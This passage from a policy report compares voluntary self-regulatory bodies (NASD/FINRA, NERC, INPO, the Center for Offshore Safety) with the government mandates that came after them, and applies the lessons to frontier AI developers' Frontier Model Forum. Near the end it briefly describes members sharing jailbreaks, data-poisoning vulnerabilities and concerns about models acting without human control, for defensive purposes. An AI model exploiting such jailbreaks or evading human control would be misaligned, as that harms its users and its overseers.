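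Some closures combine the two. The refund code had achieved its aim on refunds, and its signatories stayed until it closed. They could have kept its prevention rules as a smaller voluntary code but didn't, which suggests that they saw little value in shared rules once each firm had its own financial reason to stop fraud. If a mandate takes over one part of an AI consortium's work, the rest may need a separate reason to continue.

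### Why the cases can't give a closure rate

Six of the seven rows in the table describe closures, but the table can't be used to estimate how often voluntary bodies close, because public closures are easy to find. Suppose 100 voluntary bodies faced a mandate and ten closed. The ten would issue final reports and attract news coverage, while the other 90 would have nothing to announce. Someone who searched for closures might find all ten and no survivors, and conclude that every body facing a mandate closes, when the true rate was 10%.

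A count of closures can also be too low, because a small group may stop meeting without telling anyone or persist in name only. The cases are not typical of AI, since most come from finance and advertising, and none of these bodies existed mainly to pass technical warnings between competitors.

Gellman and Dixon came closest to a proper count, because they started with the leading schemes in one field and checked which had lasted. But they studied only a few groups, none of which faced a general mandate. Measuring how often bodies close after a mandate would require a list of every comparable body that existed before the law passed, including unremarkable ones that still operate.

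## What happens when the law gives a voluntary body official powers?

A voluntary body can also outlast a mandate by becoming part of the regulation. The EU's disinformation code did this in a limited way, gaining legal weight without giving its signatories power over one another. Two American associations, one of securities dealers and one of electric utilities, went much further. Both began without legal authority and now write binding rules for their industries and penalise companies that break them. Gaining official powers clearly helped both survive. It is harder to judge whether they still do what their founders wanted, particularly in electricity, where companies set up a second forum less than four months after the association gained its official role.

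### From a dealers' association to FINRA

American securities dealers first regulated themselves under a government programme. A 1933 law let industries write codes of conduct with legal force, and the investment bankers wrote one. The Supreme Court struck down the law in 1935, but some dealers carried on with a voluntary association. In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which let associations of dealers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and discipline their members under its supervision. Without such associations, the SEC would have needed to be a much larger agency to police thousands of small dealers itself. The voluntary association reorganised as the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) and registered in 1939.

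Membership remained optional, but the NASD could forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave each other, so a dealer outside the association had to pay the same prices as the public. Congress later had the SEC regulate the remaining outsiders directly. In 1983, 45 years after the Maloney Act, Congress ended that arrangement and required nearly all of them to join. In 2007 the NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms to form FINRA.

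FINRA's powers work in five steps:

1. **Joining.** A firm that wants to trade securities with the public must register with the SEC and, in most cases, apply to FINRA. FINRA checks its finances, managers and business plan, and can refuse it.
2. **Paying.** Members fund FINRA through yearly assessments and other fees. Congress gives it no money.
3. **Making rules.** FINRA drafts a rule and files it with the SEC, which invites public comment and must approve most rules before they take effect.
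4. **Examining.** FINRA's staff inspect members' records and question their employees. A member that refuses to cooperate can lose its membership.
5. **Punishing.** FINRA's enforcement staff bring a case before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel a firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

In the mid-2020s FINRA had about 4,000 staff, oversaw a little over 3,000 firms and spent more than $1 billion a year. Compulsory membership supports an operation of this size, and the planned AI standards body modelled on FINRA could not make membership compulsory without a statute.

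### From voluntary rules to enforceable ones in electricity

Utilities founded the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) in 1968, three years after a huge blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada. Their power lines were connected, so one company's mistake could cut off another company's customers. NERC wrote operating rules for the industry, but it couldn't fine a utility that broke them.

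On 14 August 2003 another blackout, which began in Ohio, cut power to about 50 million people. A task force from the two countries found that the utility FirstEnergy and the regional grid operator had violated the voluntary rules, according to Electricity Forum's *Electric Industry Is Urged to Be More Tightly Linked*. Making the rules compulsory was already a popular idea in Washington, but one attempt had failed in 2002 and the next was part of a huge energy bill that had stalled in the Senate. Congress finally provided for compulsory rules in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

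The Act required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. NERC was the obvious candidate, because it already had a set of rules and the engineers who understood them. It reorganised as a corporation with the same initials, and FERC's *Order Certifying North American Electric Reliability Corporation as the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006) gave it the role on 20 July. NERC submitted 107 standards, and FERC approved 83 of them in March 2007. FERC called the standards a solid foundation but wanted improvements, because NERC had written them as a first step away from voluntary rules. The approved standards became enforceable that June.

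Companies don't have to join NERC, but its standards bind every user, owner and operator of the main American grid outside Alaska and Hawaii. The table compares NERC's powers with FINRA's.

| | FINRA | NERC |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Member firms, and most firms must join | Grid companies, whether or not they are members |
| Who pays | Member firms | Electricity users in the United States and Canada |
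| Who writes the rules | FINRA | NERC, in a process open to anyone with an interest in the grid |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC | FERC |
| When a penalty takes effect | Usually after any appeal within FINRA, though the SEC can review it later | Normally on the 31st day after NERC files it with FERC |
| Can the government act alone? | Yes, the SEC can bring its own cases | Yes, FERC can enforce the standards itself |

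### What NERC gained, and what it had to give up

Conversion gave NERC an income that no single utility could withdraw. NERC's *Annual Report 2008* (2009) lists 95 employees, a budget of $34 million and about 1,800 registered companies. Electricity users covered the costs, which came to less than 9 cents for each of the 400 million people NERC served. The Lending Standards Board in Britain had collapsed after its largest members left, but a utility that gives up its NERC membership still has to follow the standards, and its customers still have to pay.

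NERC also kept its expertise. Engineers from utilities continued to serve on its technical committees, where they reviewed draft standards and studied past failures. A new government agency would have had to hire such people or manage without them.

In exchange, NERC lost the final say over its own work, and it could no longer decline FERC's orders as a voluntary body could. FERC approves NERC's budget, rules of procedure and standards, and it issued an *Order on the Electric Reliability Organization's Three-Year Performance Assessment* (2010). In May 2008 NERC's trustees changed the risk ratings attached to its cybersecurity standards because FERC had told them to. They asked for the minutes to record the industry's concerns about such directives. Two years later, NERC (2010) urged FERC to reconsider an order to change NERC's process for writing standards, which FERC had previously approved.

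### Do the members run their own regulator?

Critics of self-regulation expect companies to use a converted body for their own benefit, and the NASD gave them a good example. In 1996 the SEC censured it for failing to police dealers who had coordinated their price quotes for Nasdaq stocks, which made trading more expensive for investors. In response, the NASD separated its regulatory staff from the stock market it ran and gave people from outside the industry more influence on its board. The SEC could force changes because it supervised the NASD, a power nobody would have had over a purely voluntary association.

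NERC tries to prevent capture by requiring its trustees to be independent and to give up conflicting jobs and investments. But these rules don't cover every group within NERC. In June 2008 the president of the Electricity Consumers Resource Council objected to a planned seven-member group that would set policy for NERC's centre for sharing information about security threats. Five of the seven would be chief executives from the industry, and he complained that consumers, "those that pay the bills", would have no place. His memo appears in NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting Agenda* (2008), alongside a draft charter that gives the reason for the choice, a strong preference for people with experience of running electricity systems, which few consumers have.

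Reserving seats for consumers doesn't always solve the problem. NERC's Operating Committee had two open seats for small electricity customers that summer, and nobody ran for either. A utility can pay an engineer to attend meetings all year, while a household that saves a few cents from a better standard has no reason to send anyone.

### Weak enforcement, or too much of it

An industry body might also be reluctant to punish companies it knows well. NERC started slowly. In May 2008, eleven months after the standards became enforceable, it was still preparing to announce its first batch of confirmed violations.

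But reluctance was probably not the main cause. By February 2009 NERC was receiving about 100 potential violations a month and had a backlog, according to its *Board of Trustees Meeting Agenda* (2009). That rate equals 1,200 a year, or two for every three companies on its register. NERC's president, Rick Sergel, blamed the backlog on "complete attention to detail" and conceded that the industry's complaint about too many "ticky-tack" standards was fair. He planned to concentrate on the 12 most important cases and to handle minor administrative violations more like speeding tickets.

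The backlog suggests a risk other than leniency. A body that enforces every rule may spend so much time on paperwork that it neglects serious hazards. Its members then learn to keep better records without necessarily running a safer grid.

### The burden on smaller firms

Large companies can use technical rules to keep out competitors. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *NERC's plan to set electric grid standards raises questions*, before NERC had legal powers, independent power producers complained that utilities used reliability as an excuse to deny them access to the grid, and many distrusted a standards body outside FERC's control. The utilities replied that their lines couldn't carry the extra load. Giving NERC legal powers partly addressed the complaint, because FERC now has to approve each standard and anyone affected can take part in writing it.

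Giving a voluntary body official powers doesn't remove the cost of compliance, which falls harder on small firms because they need much of the same paperwork as large ones. FINRA had about 5,000 members when it formed in 2007, well over 1.5 times as many as in the mid-2020s. Small brokers often blame regulation for the decline. The 2008 financial crisis and mergers also contributed, and many brokers moved into investment advice, which FINRA doesn't regulate, so the decline isn't a measure of the burden of FINRA's rules.

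### Can a private body hold this much power?

Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, has challenged FINRA's right to exist in its present form. FINRA sanctioned Alpine in 2022 and ordered it to stop certain conduct. FINRA later began fast-track proceedings to expel the firm, and Alpine asked the federal courts to halt the proceedings.

Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* sets out Alpine's two alternative arguments. The first, known as the private nondelegation argument, is that if FINRA is private, it wields too much government power, because Congress can't hand official power to a private body without enough government control. The second is that if FINRA is part of the government, nobody appointed its officers as the Constitution requires. FINRA has difficulty answering both arguments together, because the more it stresses the SEC's control over it, the more it resembles a government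 agency. FINRA's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) describes it as a private corporation that continues a centuries-old tradition of self-regulation in securities.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington gave Alpine a narrow victory. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) reports that all three judges agreed that FINRA could not expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, but they split two to one on FINRA's wider authority. The majority didn't decide whether FINRA's officers needed a constitutional appointment. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues* reports that expulsion was a special case because a firm that exists to trade securities can do nothing else while it appeals, whereas a person barred by FINRA can find other work. Several individual brokers have nonetheless brought similar suits.

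Both sides found something to like in the ruling. Alpine's lawyer, Maranda Fritz, pointed to the court's view that FINRA's procedures probably violated the nondelegation doctrine, while FINRA said its daily operations would not change (both are quoted in The Wealth Advisor's *Appellate Court Blocks Finra Expelling Alpine Securities*). Alpine asked the Supreme Court for a broader ruling, but on 2 June 2025 the Court declined to hear the case. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) notes that the refusal leaves FINRA's structure intact but open to later challenges.

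On 23 April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled against Alpine and a second firm, Scottsdale Capital Advisors. She found that they had not adequately supported most of their constitutional claims, and held that they would have to take the remaining one, that firms facing FINRA penalties have a right to a jury trial, directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). The case has therefore had little practical effect. FINRA can still examine and fine its members, but the SEC must review an expulsion before it takes effect.

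NERC may be safer from this kind of challenge, because FERC receives notice of each penalty before it takes effect. FERC also notes that the 2005 Act says the reliability organisation is not a government agency. That wording doesn't help NERC against the argument about private power. It does help against the argument about appointments, but may not settle it, because the Supreme Court has treated Amtrak, the passenger railway, as part of the government despite a statute that says otherwise. A US law that gives a voluntary body official powers should probably require from the start that the government review the most severe penalties before they take effect.

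### A second forum for candid talk

Enforcement also makes it riskier for members to admit mistakes to each other. After June 2007, for example, a utility that described a near miss caused by late tree trimming might be providing evidence of a violation, which then carried a maximum penalty of $1 million a day.

On 1 November 2006, about seven months before the standards became enforceable, NERC's trustees approved a charter for a new Transmission Owners and Operators Forum. Members would share good practices, lessons from near misses and detailed performance data, and give each other "candid peer-to-peer assessments". They would fund the Forum through a $5,000 joining fee and annual dues, half of which depended on a member's size. The Forum was initially open mainly to companies with at least 200 miles of transmission lines, but in 2008 its steering committee proposed lowering the minimum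 to 50 miles to attract a wider range of members.

The founders of what is now the North American Transmission Forum wanted to do better than the compulsory standards required, according to its chief executive, Tom Galloway. In T&D World's *Tackling Today's Reliability Challenges*, he traces both the standards and the Forum to the 2003 blackout. He argues that the standards secure an adequate level of reliability, while the 16 charter members wanted to preserve excellence "through candid information exchange". He doesn't mention NERC's power to punish as a reason for founding the Forum.

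The Forum's charter gives little support to the theory, suggested by the timing, that utilities wanted somewhere to talk without the enforcer hearing. The Forum began inside NERC, most of its staff were legally NERC employees, and a senior NERC executive could attend its regular steering committee meetings. If the Forum learned of an apparent violation by a member, it would first encourage the company to report itself. If the company didn't, the Forum's chairman had to tell the company's chief executive. If that failed too, and the Forum still believed the allegation, the chairman had to inform NERC.

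These terms might reassure a company that wanted to discuss a problem before deciding what to report, because it would get two chances to come forward first, but they would not attract one that wanted to hide violations. The charter's confidentiality rules soon caused a dispute. In May 2008 the Forum was trying to settle it with TAPS, a group of utilities that rely on other companies' transmission lines. The minutes don't record the objection, but such utilities could reasonably dislike private meetings between the owners of those lines.

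Other evidence from 2008 suggests that advice and enforcement were becoming hard to combine. NERC had its own programme for evaluating companies' readiness to run the grid, and by May the industry was questioning its continued value. At the same board meeting, the Forum announced its first performance review, which would cover operator training, operating tools and tree trimming, with site visits modelled on those of the nuclear industry's peer-inspection body. Companies were therefore starting to pay for advice from each other at a time when they doubted the value of their regulator's advice. Cost or duplication might explain those doubts, though, and the minutes don't record anyone attributing them to fear of punishment.

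The mandate also gave the Forum new work, an example of crowding in. The Forum planned workshops to help members understand NERC's tree-trimming standards and began posting information about compliance. It also collected equipment data beyond what NERC gathered.

The Forum later became a separate organisation. NERC's trustees still listed it under its old name in August 2009, but by November 2010 their agenda listed the North American Transmission Forum, almost certainly the same body. Members may have wanted more distance from NERC because of its enforcement role, or they may equally have wanted control over their own staff and money. Galloway's article doesn't discuss the separation. NERC's enforcement role is a plausible reason for the Forum's independence, but the available evidence doesn't document it as a reason for the Forum's creation.

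The two bodies are independent but not hostile to each other. A former chair of the Forum's board has also led NERC's committee on reliability risks, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Board of Directors* page. Galloway says the Forum's members own a large majority of the high-voltage network and that membership has grown steadily. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and membership doesn't measure how frankly companies speak once they join.

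NERC kept its threat-sharing centre but separated it from its enforcement work, according to Akarinohon's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. A presidential directive had encouraged industries to create such centres without regulatory or law enforcement roles. Separating the work internally is cheaper than setting up a second organisation, but a utility that reports its own weakness has to trust NERC to maintain the separation.

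## Why did nuclear power's peer-inspection body survive alongside a regulator?

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose site visits the North American Transmission Forum copied, has inspected American nuclear plants for more than 40 years without any legal power over them. The plants also answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can shut them down. INPO is probably the best-known voluntary body working next to a strong mandate. Unusually, the NRC came first, so INPO never had to survive the regulator's arrival. A better test came later, when the law made the training of plant staff compulsory after INPO had begun accrediting it.

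### A voluntary body in a regulated industry

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC had overseen utilities since 1975, but they could still hope to avoid more regulation. They also worried about each other's plants. According to an NRC transcript, one of INPO's first directors told the commissioners that by April and May many utilities could see that they "had best establish a mechanism to help each other focus on safety". INPO opened in December 1979. Its president later wrote that its early work covered evaluating plants, accrediting training, sharing operating experience and helping plants in difficulty (Pate 1986).

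INPO now has 22 members, including every company with a licence to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. INPO's own account of its work, in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, gives a budget of about $110 million, mostly from dues. That is up to $5 million per member on average, roughly ten times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue per member. INPO has about 375 staff. Utilities lend it about a third of its technical staff for 18 to 24 months at a time, and it expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. Many managers who receive INPO's inspectors have therefore probably inspected someone else's plant.

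### From the visit to the rating

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years, alternating between a full peer review by 18 to 25 specialists and a smaller visit. The smaller visit can involve as few as four people, but INPO sends more if the plant's record is poor.

Before a visit, INPO analyses the plant's data and may watch a refuelling shutdown, when the workload is high. On site, the team observes maintenance, fire protection, radiation protection and other work, and watches control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. It compares this work with INPO's written standards, which often go beyond the NRC's rules. It then scores the plant from 1 to 5, where 1 is the best, and presents the results to the utility's chief executive.

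The team often also gives the chief executive its impressions, including suspicions it can't yet support with data. An NRC inspector would find this harder, because the agency may have to defend its findings in a legal dispute. A visiting engineer can say that the night shift seems careless, and the company can look into it.

Chief executives have also faced pressure from their peers. For years INPO's president showed the companies' ratings by name at their annual conference, so an executive with a bad score sat among peers who knew it. It is unclear how openly INPO does this today. Its 2025 account mentions the conference but also lists plant-specific evaluation results as information members should not share.

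If a company doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive goes to the company's chief executive, then if necessary to its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

Suspension from INPO matters partly because of insurance. INPO sends its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's collective insurer, and the results affect what members pay. Federal rules require plants to carry property insurance, and Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear policy, thinks a plant outside INPO would find this insurance nearly impossible to get. If he is right, the insurance requirement makes INPO membership almost compulsory, even though it is formally voluntary.

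Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner also has to help pay if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers. A utility in Arizona therefore has a financial interest in how well one in Pennsylvania trains its operators.

### Peach Bottom

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the main study of INPO. After well over a hundred interviews, Rees concluded that safety practices before Three Mile Island had been appalling and that INPO did much to change them. He called the arrangement communitarian regulation, meaning that companies hold one another to shared standards because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. But he thought INPO's influence depended on the NRC, since a company that defied its peers knew the regulator could step in.

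Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric, illustrates both parts of the argument. In 1984 the NRC proposed a $30,000 fine over violations there. According to Three Mile Island Alert, a local campaign group, INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" that December and called the problems longstanding. The company seems to have cared more about finishing a new plant at Limerick.

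On 31 March 1987, more than two years after INPO's warning, the NRC ordered both of Peach Bottom's reactors to shut down. Operators had been sleeping on the job, playing video games and having rubber-band fights. Three Mile Island Alert's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom* records that INPO's president, Zack Pate, called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". It also says that INPO returned in October and found "little clearly demonstrable action" to hold corporate managers accountable. The company's chairman and president both left in 1988, and the NRC let the plant restart in 1989.

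INPO had identified the decline early but couldn't make the company fix it. The NRC's shutdown order forced the company to act because the plant couldn't earn money while it was closed. INPO's criticism of senior management then carried more weight, since the company needed to convince both the regulator and its peers that it had changed. The NRC might have forced the same changes without INPO, and one case can't rule that out. But without the NRC's power to close the plant, the company could probably have kept ignoring INPO.

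### When training became compulsory

INPO's training programme offers the closest nuclear parallel to a mandate taking over voluntary work. In a law signed in January 1983, Congress told the NRC to issue regulations or guidance on training within a year. That August, INPO's accrediting board approved its first five training programmes, all at Duke Power's Oconee plant.

When NRC staff proposed a binding rule in February 1984, two industry officials predicted that it would crowd out voluntary effort. INPO's retiring president, Eugene Wilkinson, warned that it would "bring most of the industry accreditation effort to a halt". *Training and Qualification*, the NRC's history of the dispute, reports that an official of another industry group said a rule would "destroy industry initiative", because companies would settle for meeting the legal minimum.

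The NRC initially gave way. In a policy statement of March 1985, it endorsed INPO's accreditation and promised no new training rules for two years if the industry did what it had agreed to do. Pate said INPO would publicly name utilities that missed its deadlines. By early 1986 it had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites. The threat of a rule probably encouraged the industry to hurry, as the theory of regulatory threat predicts.

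Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that the NRC's policy statement on training wasn't enough, and in April 1990 a federal appeals court agreed. The court held that Congress had told the NRC to set requirements, and that "nonmandatory suggestions fail to do this". NRC staff then drafted a detailed rule, but the commissioners unanimously rejected it, partly because it might disrupt training programmes that already worked. The version they adopted in April 1993 required each plant to base its training on a systematic analysis of the jobs its staff did. The programmes INPO accredited already did this, so the NRC accepted accreditation as a way to comply.

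Wilkinson's prediction was wrong. Thirty years after the rule, every operating nuclear power plant in the country still had accredited training programmes, according to a 2023 NRC report. But the commissioners had designed the rule around INPO's work. If they had adopted their staff's first draft, utilities might have had to satisfy two sets of requirements, and the voluntary one would have been easier to drop. The case is therefore good evidence that a mandate can preserve a voluntary body when regulators accept the body's work as compliance, but weaker evidence about mandates under which regulators don't accept it.

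### Who does what, and what changed in 2026

INPO and the NRC divide the rest of their work through a memorandum of agreement. The NRC checks whether plants obey federal rules, while INPO judges them against its own higher standards. NRC staff can observe INPO's accrediting board and, if the company that runs the plant agrees, its plant evaluations. INPO also collects operating data that the NRC uses in its own oversight, which saves plants from reporting the same figures twice.

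If INPO's staff find something that a company must report to the regulator, the NRC, they tell the company first. If the company still doesn't report it, INPO has to make sure the NRC finds out. This limits confidentiality but makes the arrangement easier for the NRC to accept.

The agreement dates from December 2022, and the two bodies were still using it at their annual meeting in August 2026, according to an NRC notice. The larger change is that the NRC now inspects less itself. On 25 March 2026, its commissioners voted for changes that, with others made or proposed since 2025, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. A typical two-reactor site would go from about 2,000 hours a year to 1,250.

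The official case for the cut rests on plants' safety records. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, the NRC's executive director for operations reported that events with a raised risk of damaging a reactor's core had fallen by about 60% in 25 years, and that emergency shutdowns had roughly halved (King, 2026). King acknowledged that these trends can't be used to work out exactly how many hours of inspection a plant needs. President Trump had also ordered the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry.

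INPO helps the NRC's leaders defend the change. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, has cited the industry's safety culture as a reason for fewer inspections. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that he called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The NRC therefore relies more on INPO in practice, even though INPO has no new powers. That could be a mistake if Rees was right that INPO's influence comes partly from the NRC. But the NRC plans to keep at least two resident inspectors at every existing plant and can still close a plant, which should limit the danger.

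New reactor companies are a more immediate problem for INPO. By April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, told Camacho that it was too early to commit because the NRC had not yet settled how it would oversee small commercial reactors. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more potential suppliers, and many of the newcomers are years from generating electricity. But a company that has never run a plant lacks the memory of Three Mile Island that persuaded the utilities to support INPO, and may see membership as an extra cost.

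### Criticisms of INPO

The most obvious complaint is that INPO keeps its plant scores secret, even from people who live nearby. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily and in confidence. INPO argues that plant staff would stop speaking frankly if outsiders could use its reports against them. This is plausible, especially since companies can use each other's admissions in lawsuits, but the secrecy means the public has to rely on the NRC to notice if INPO is too lenient.

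Critics have also accused the NRC of leaving its work to the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that monitors government misconduct, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The NRC shut down Peach Bottom that same year, so it could clearly act when a case was bad enough. It is less clear that it acted soon enough, given what INPO had found in 1984.

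Measuring INPO's effect is difficult because every American nuclear utility belongs to it, leaving no non-members for comparison, unlike in the Dutch study of financial firms. American plants have become safer and more reliable since 1979, which could reflect INPO's work, tougher regulation, better equipment or the closure of older reactors. Camacho mentions a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns. Even INPO's Jeff Place gives utility teams "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

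INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had been growing for years, and having two sets of inspectors didn't help because neither INPO nor the NRC caught it in time. In 2003 INPO began visiting plants to look for such leaks.

### The Center for Offshore Safety

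The offshore oil industry tried to copy INPO after the Deepwater Horizon explosion in April 2010 killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill. A presidential commission recommended an industry-funded safety body on the same model, and the Center for Offshore Safety followed in 2011. At about the same time, the government made safety-management programmes compulsory. By 2015 every operator on the US outer continental shelf had to have one and undergo audits, according to *SEMS, safety audits loom large after recent government mandates* (Williams, 2015), an article from the Center.

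The mandate created work for the Center because companies needed help with their programmes and audits. Bud's Offshore Energy, a specialist blog, credits the Center with improving safety management and spreading good practice, but says the Center has not gathered enough data to assess the industry's safety. The Center therefore seems to have benefited from the mandate without gaining INPO's influence.

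One reason is that members don't face the same pressure from their peers. The auditors remove the company's name from their reports before sending them to the Center. That protects confidentiality, but it also means the Center can't ask an executive to explain a bad result.

Another weakness is that the Center's founder and parent, the American Petroleum Institute, is the oil and gas industry's main trade association and lobbies for the industry. The commission had doubted that a lobbying group could run a credible safety body. INPO avoids campaigning for nuclear power to protect its credibility.

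The offshore oil industry's structure also makes INPO's approach harder to copy. Contractors employ most offshore workers, according to the National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023), so a visit to an oil company may miss many of the people whose mistakes could cause an accident. Oil companies also don't depend on a common insurer. BP itself paid most of the cost of the Deepwater Horizon spill, whereas a nuclear utility could owe money for an accident at another company's plant.

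Oil companies learned that one firm's accident could hurt them all when the government stopped deepwater drilling for several months in 2010, even for companies that had nothing to do with the spill. Yet the industry did not create an equivalent of INPO, so a shared threat is probably not enough by itself to produce one.

The Center has weaker tools than INPO, but it is uncertain whether this makes it less effective at preventing accidents. According to a Duke University analysis of offshore regulation, the effect of safety-management rules is almost impossible to measure because nobody can observe safety directly.

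### INPO's conditions and frontier AI

INPO started with a combination of advantages that AI developers only partly share. The nuclear companies were few, had a common reputation and a collective insurer, and didn't compete for customers. A strong regulator also backed INPO's advice.

Politicians are more likely than customers to judge AI developers as a group. Australia's planned obligations for every frontier developer followed an incident that involved only OpenAI, so one company's mistake could burden them all. But a customer who stops trusting one chatbot can switch to another, so a developer might gain sales from a rival's accident. That would have been almost impossible for a utility after Three Mile Island.

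The Frontier Model Forum has six members to INPO's 22, so it can more easily notice when one company contributes nothing. But INPO includes every licensed operator, while the Forum excludes some important developers, including all the Chinese ones. Forum members could improve their own safety and still suffer the political consequences of an accident at a company they had never inspected.

Competition is a bigger obstacle to peer inspection in AI than in nuclear power. When INPO began, most utilities had local monopolies, so a visiting engineer from another state couldn't take their customers. Some plants now compete to sell electricity, and INPO says they still share safety information. But those plants all sell the same product, while an engineer inspecting a rival AI developer might learn how an unreleased model works. An AI inspection body could use independent experts instead, though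 they would lack some of the current knowledge that makes INPO's borrowed staff valuable.

AI developers also have no collective insurer like NEIL, and no law makes them pay for one another's accidents. A government could require them to buy insurance from a common pool, which could ask for inspection reports and charge careless companies more. Insurers would struggle to price cover for a catastrophe that has never happened. Nuclear insurers faced a similar problem in the 1950s, and Congress made cover possible by limiting liability and having the government take on part of the risk.

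The last condition, a strong regulator, exists more clearly in Europe than in the United States. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Given the size of the companies, California's maximum fine is closer to the $30,000 fine at Peach Bottom than to the shutdown order. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model is still only a proposal. Until an American regulator has that power, a developer could carry on despite a warning from its peers, as Philadelphia Electric did in 1984.

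## Does compulsory incident reporting end voluntary sharing?

American nuclear plant operators must report serious events to the NRC, and they also tell each other about problems through INPO. AI developers are beginning to work under a similar arrangement. State and European laws require them to report certain incidents, while the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange warnings by agreement. If the required reports and the voluntary exchange serve the same purpose, companies have good reason to drop the exchange.

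The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) argues that compulsory incident reporting does not end voluntary sharing. Incident reporting sends information one way, from a company to an authority, after an event that meets a legal definition. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and is meant to prevent incidents. The brief distinguishes both from incident response, which means containing a problem once someone has found it.

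The difference matters most for near misses, such as a filter catching instructions for a weapon just before they reach a user. The Forum thinks voluntary channels suit such cases better. It also warns that companies would share less if sharing accidentally triggered a duty to report.

The warning is sensible, but it also suits the Forum's members, who would have to report. If nothing said to other developers reached a regulator, six companies could know about a serious incident while the government did not. INPO deals with this by making sure the NRC finds out if a plant fails to report something it should. The Forum recommends no equivalent in its brief. In slides with the same title for a government workshop two days later, it described itself as "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

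### What the Forum's members share

The Forum announced its sharing agreement on 28 March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page. It covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means corrupting the material a model learns from.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who might be behind them and how they work.
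- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act without human control.

Only member companies can take part, and they may use what they receive only for nine listed safety and security purposes. For example, a member could use a jailbreak shared by a rival to test its own model or to generate training data to fix the same weakness, but not to improve its product generally.

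The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers to settle the agreement's scope and legal protections. In the meantime, the Forum tried the simpler approach of alerting researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models.

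The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts, questions that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose, and to build datasets for testing how models answer them. The May brief adds that sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

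Neither document gives the number of warnings, the number of companies that sent them, or an example of a flaw that was fixed. Describing a flaw can help attackers, so some secrecy is reasonable, but publishing the counts would not help them. The claims are good evidence that the system operates, but weak evidence of how much it contributes to safety.

In the months after California's reporting duty began on 1 January 2026, the Forum was planning to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership and to explore sharing with governments. In November it proposed its jailbreak ratings. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) likened them to CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rate software flaws. A common scale makes sharing more useful, because a company that receives 50 warnings can decide which to deal with first.

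None of this looks like crowding out. But it is a mild test, because California's mandate barely touches what the Forum's members share.

### Sharing to stop model copying

In April 2026, the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that three of the Forum's members were using it to detect unauthorised distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, which often costs far less than starting from scratch. Developers routinely distil their own models, but the American companies object when others distil theirs in breach of their terms of service. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing so. OpenAI confirmed that it was sharing information about the practice through the Forum. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

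Companies can detect copying partly because it takes so many requests. A copier that loses its accounts at one company can try another, so each company benefits from knowing what the others have seen.

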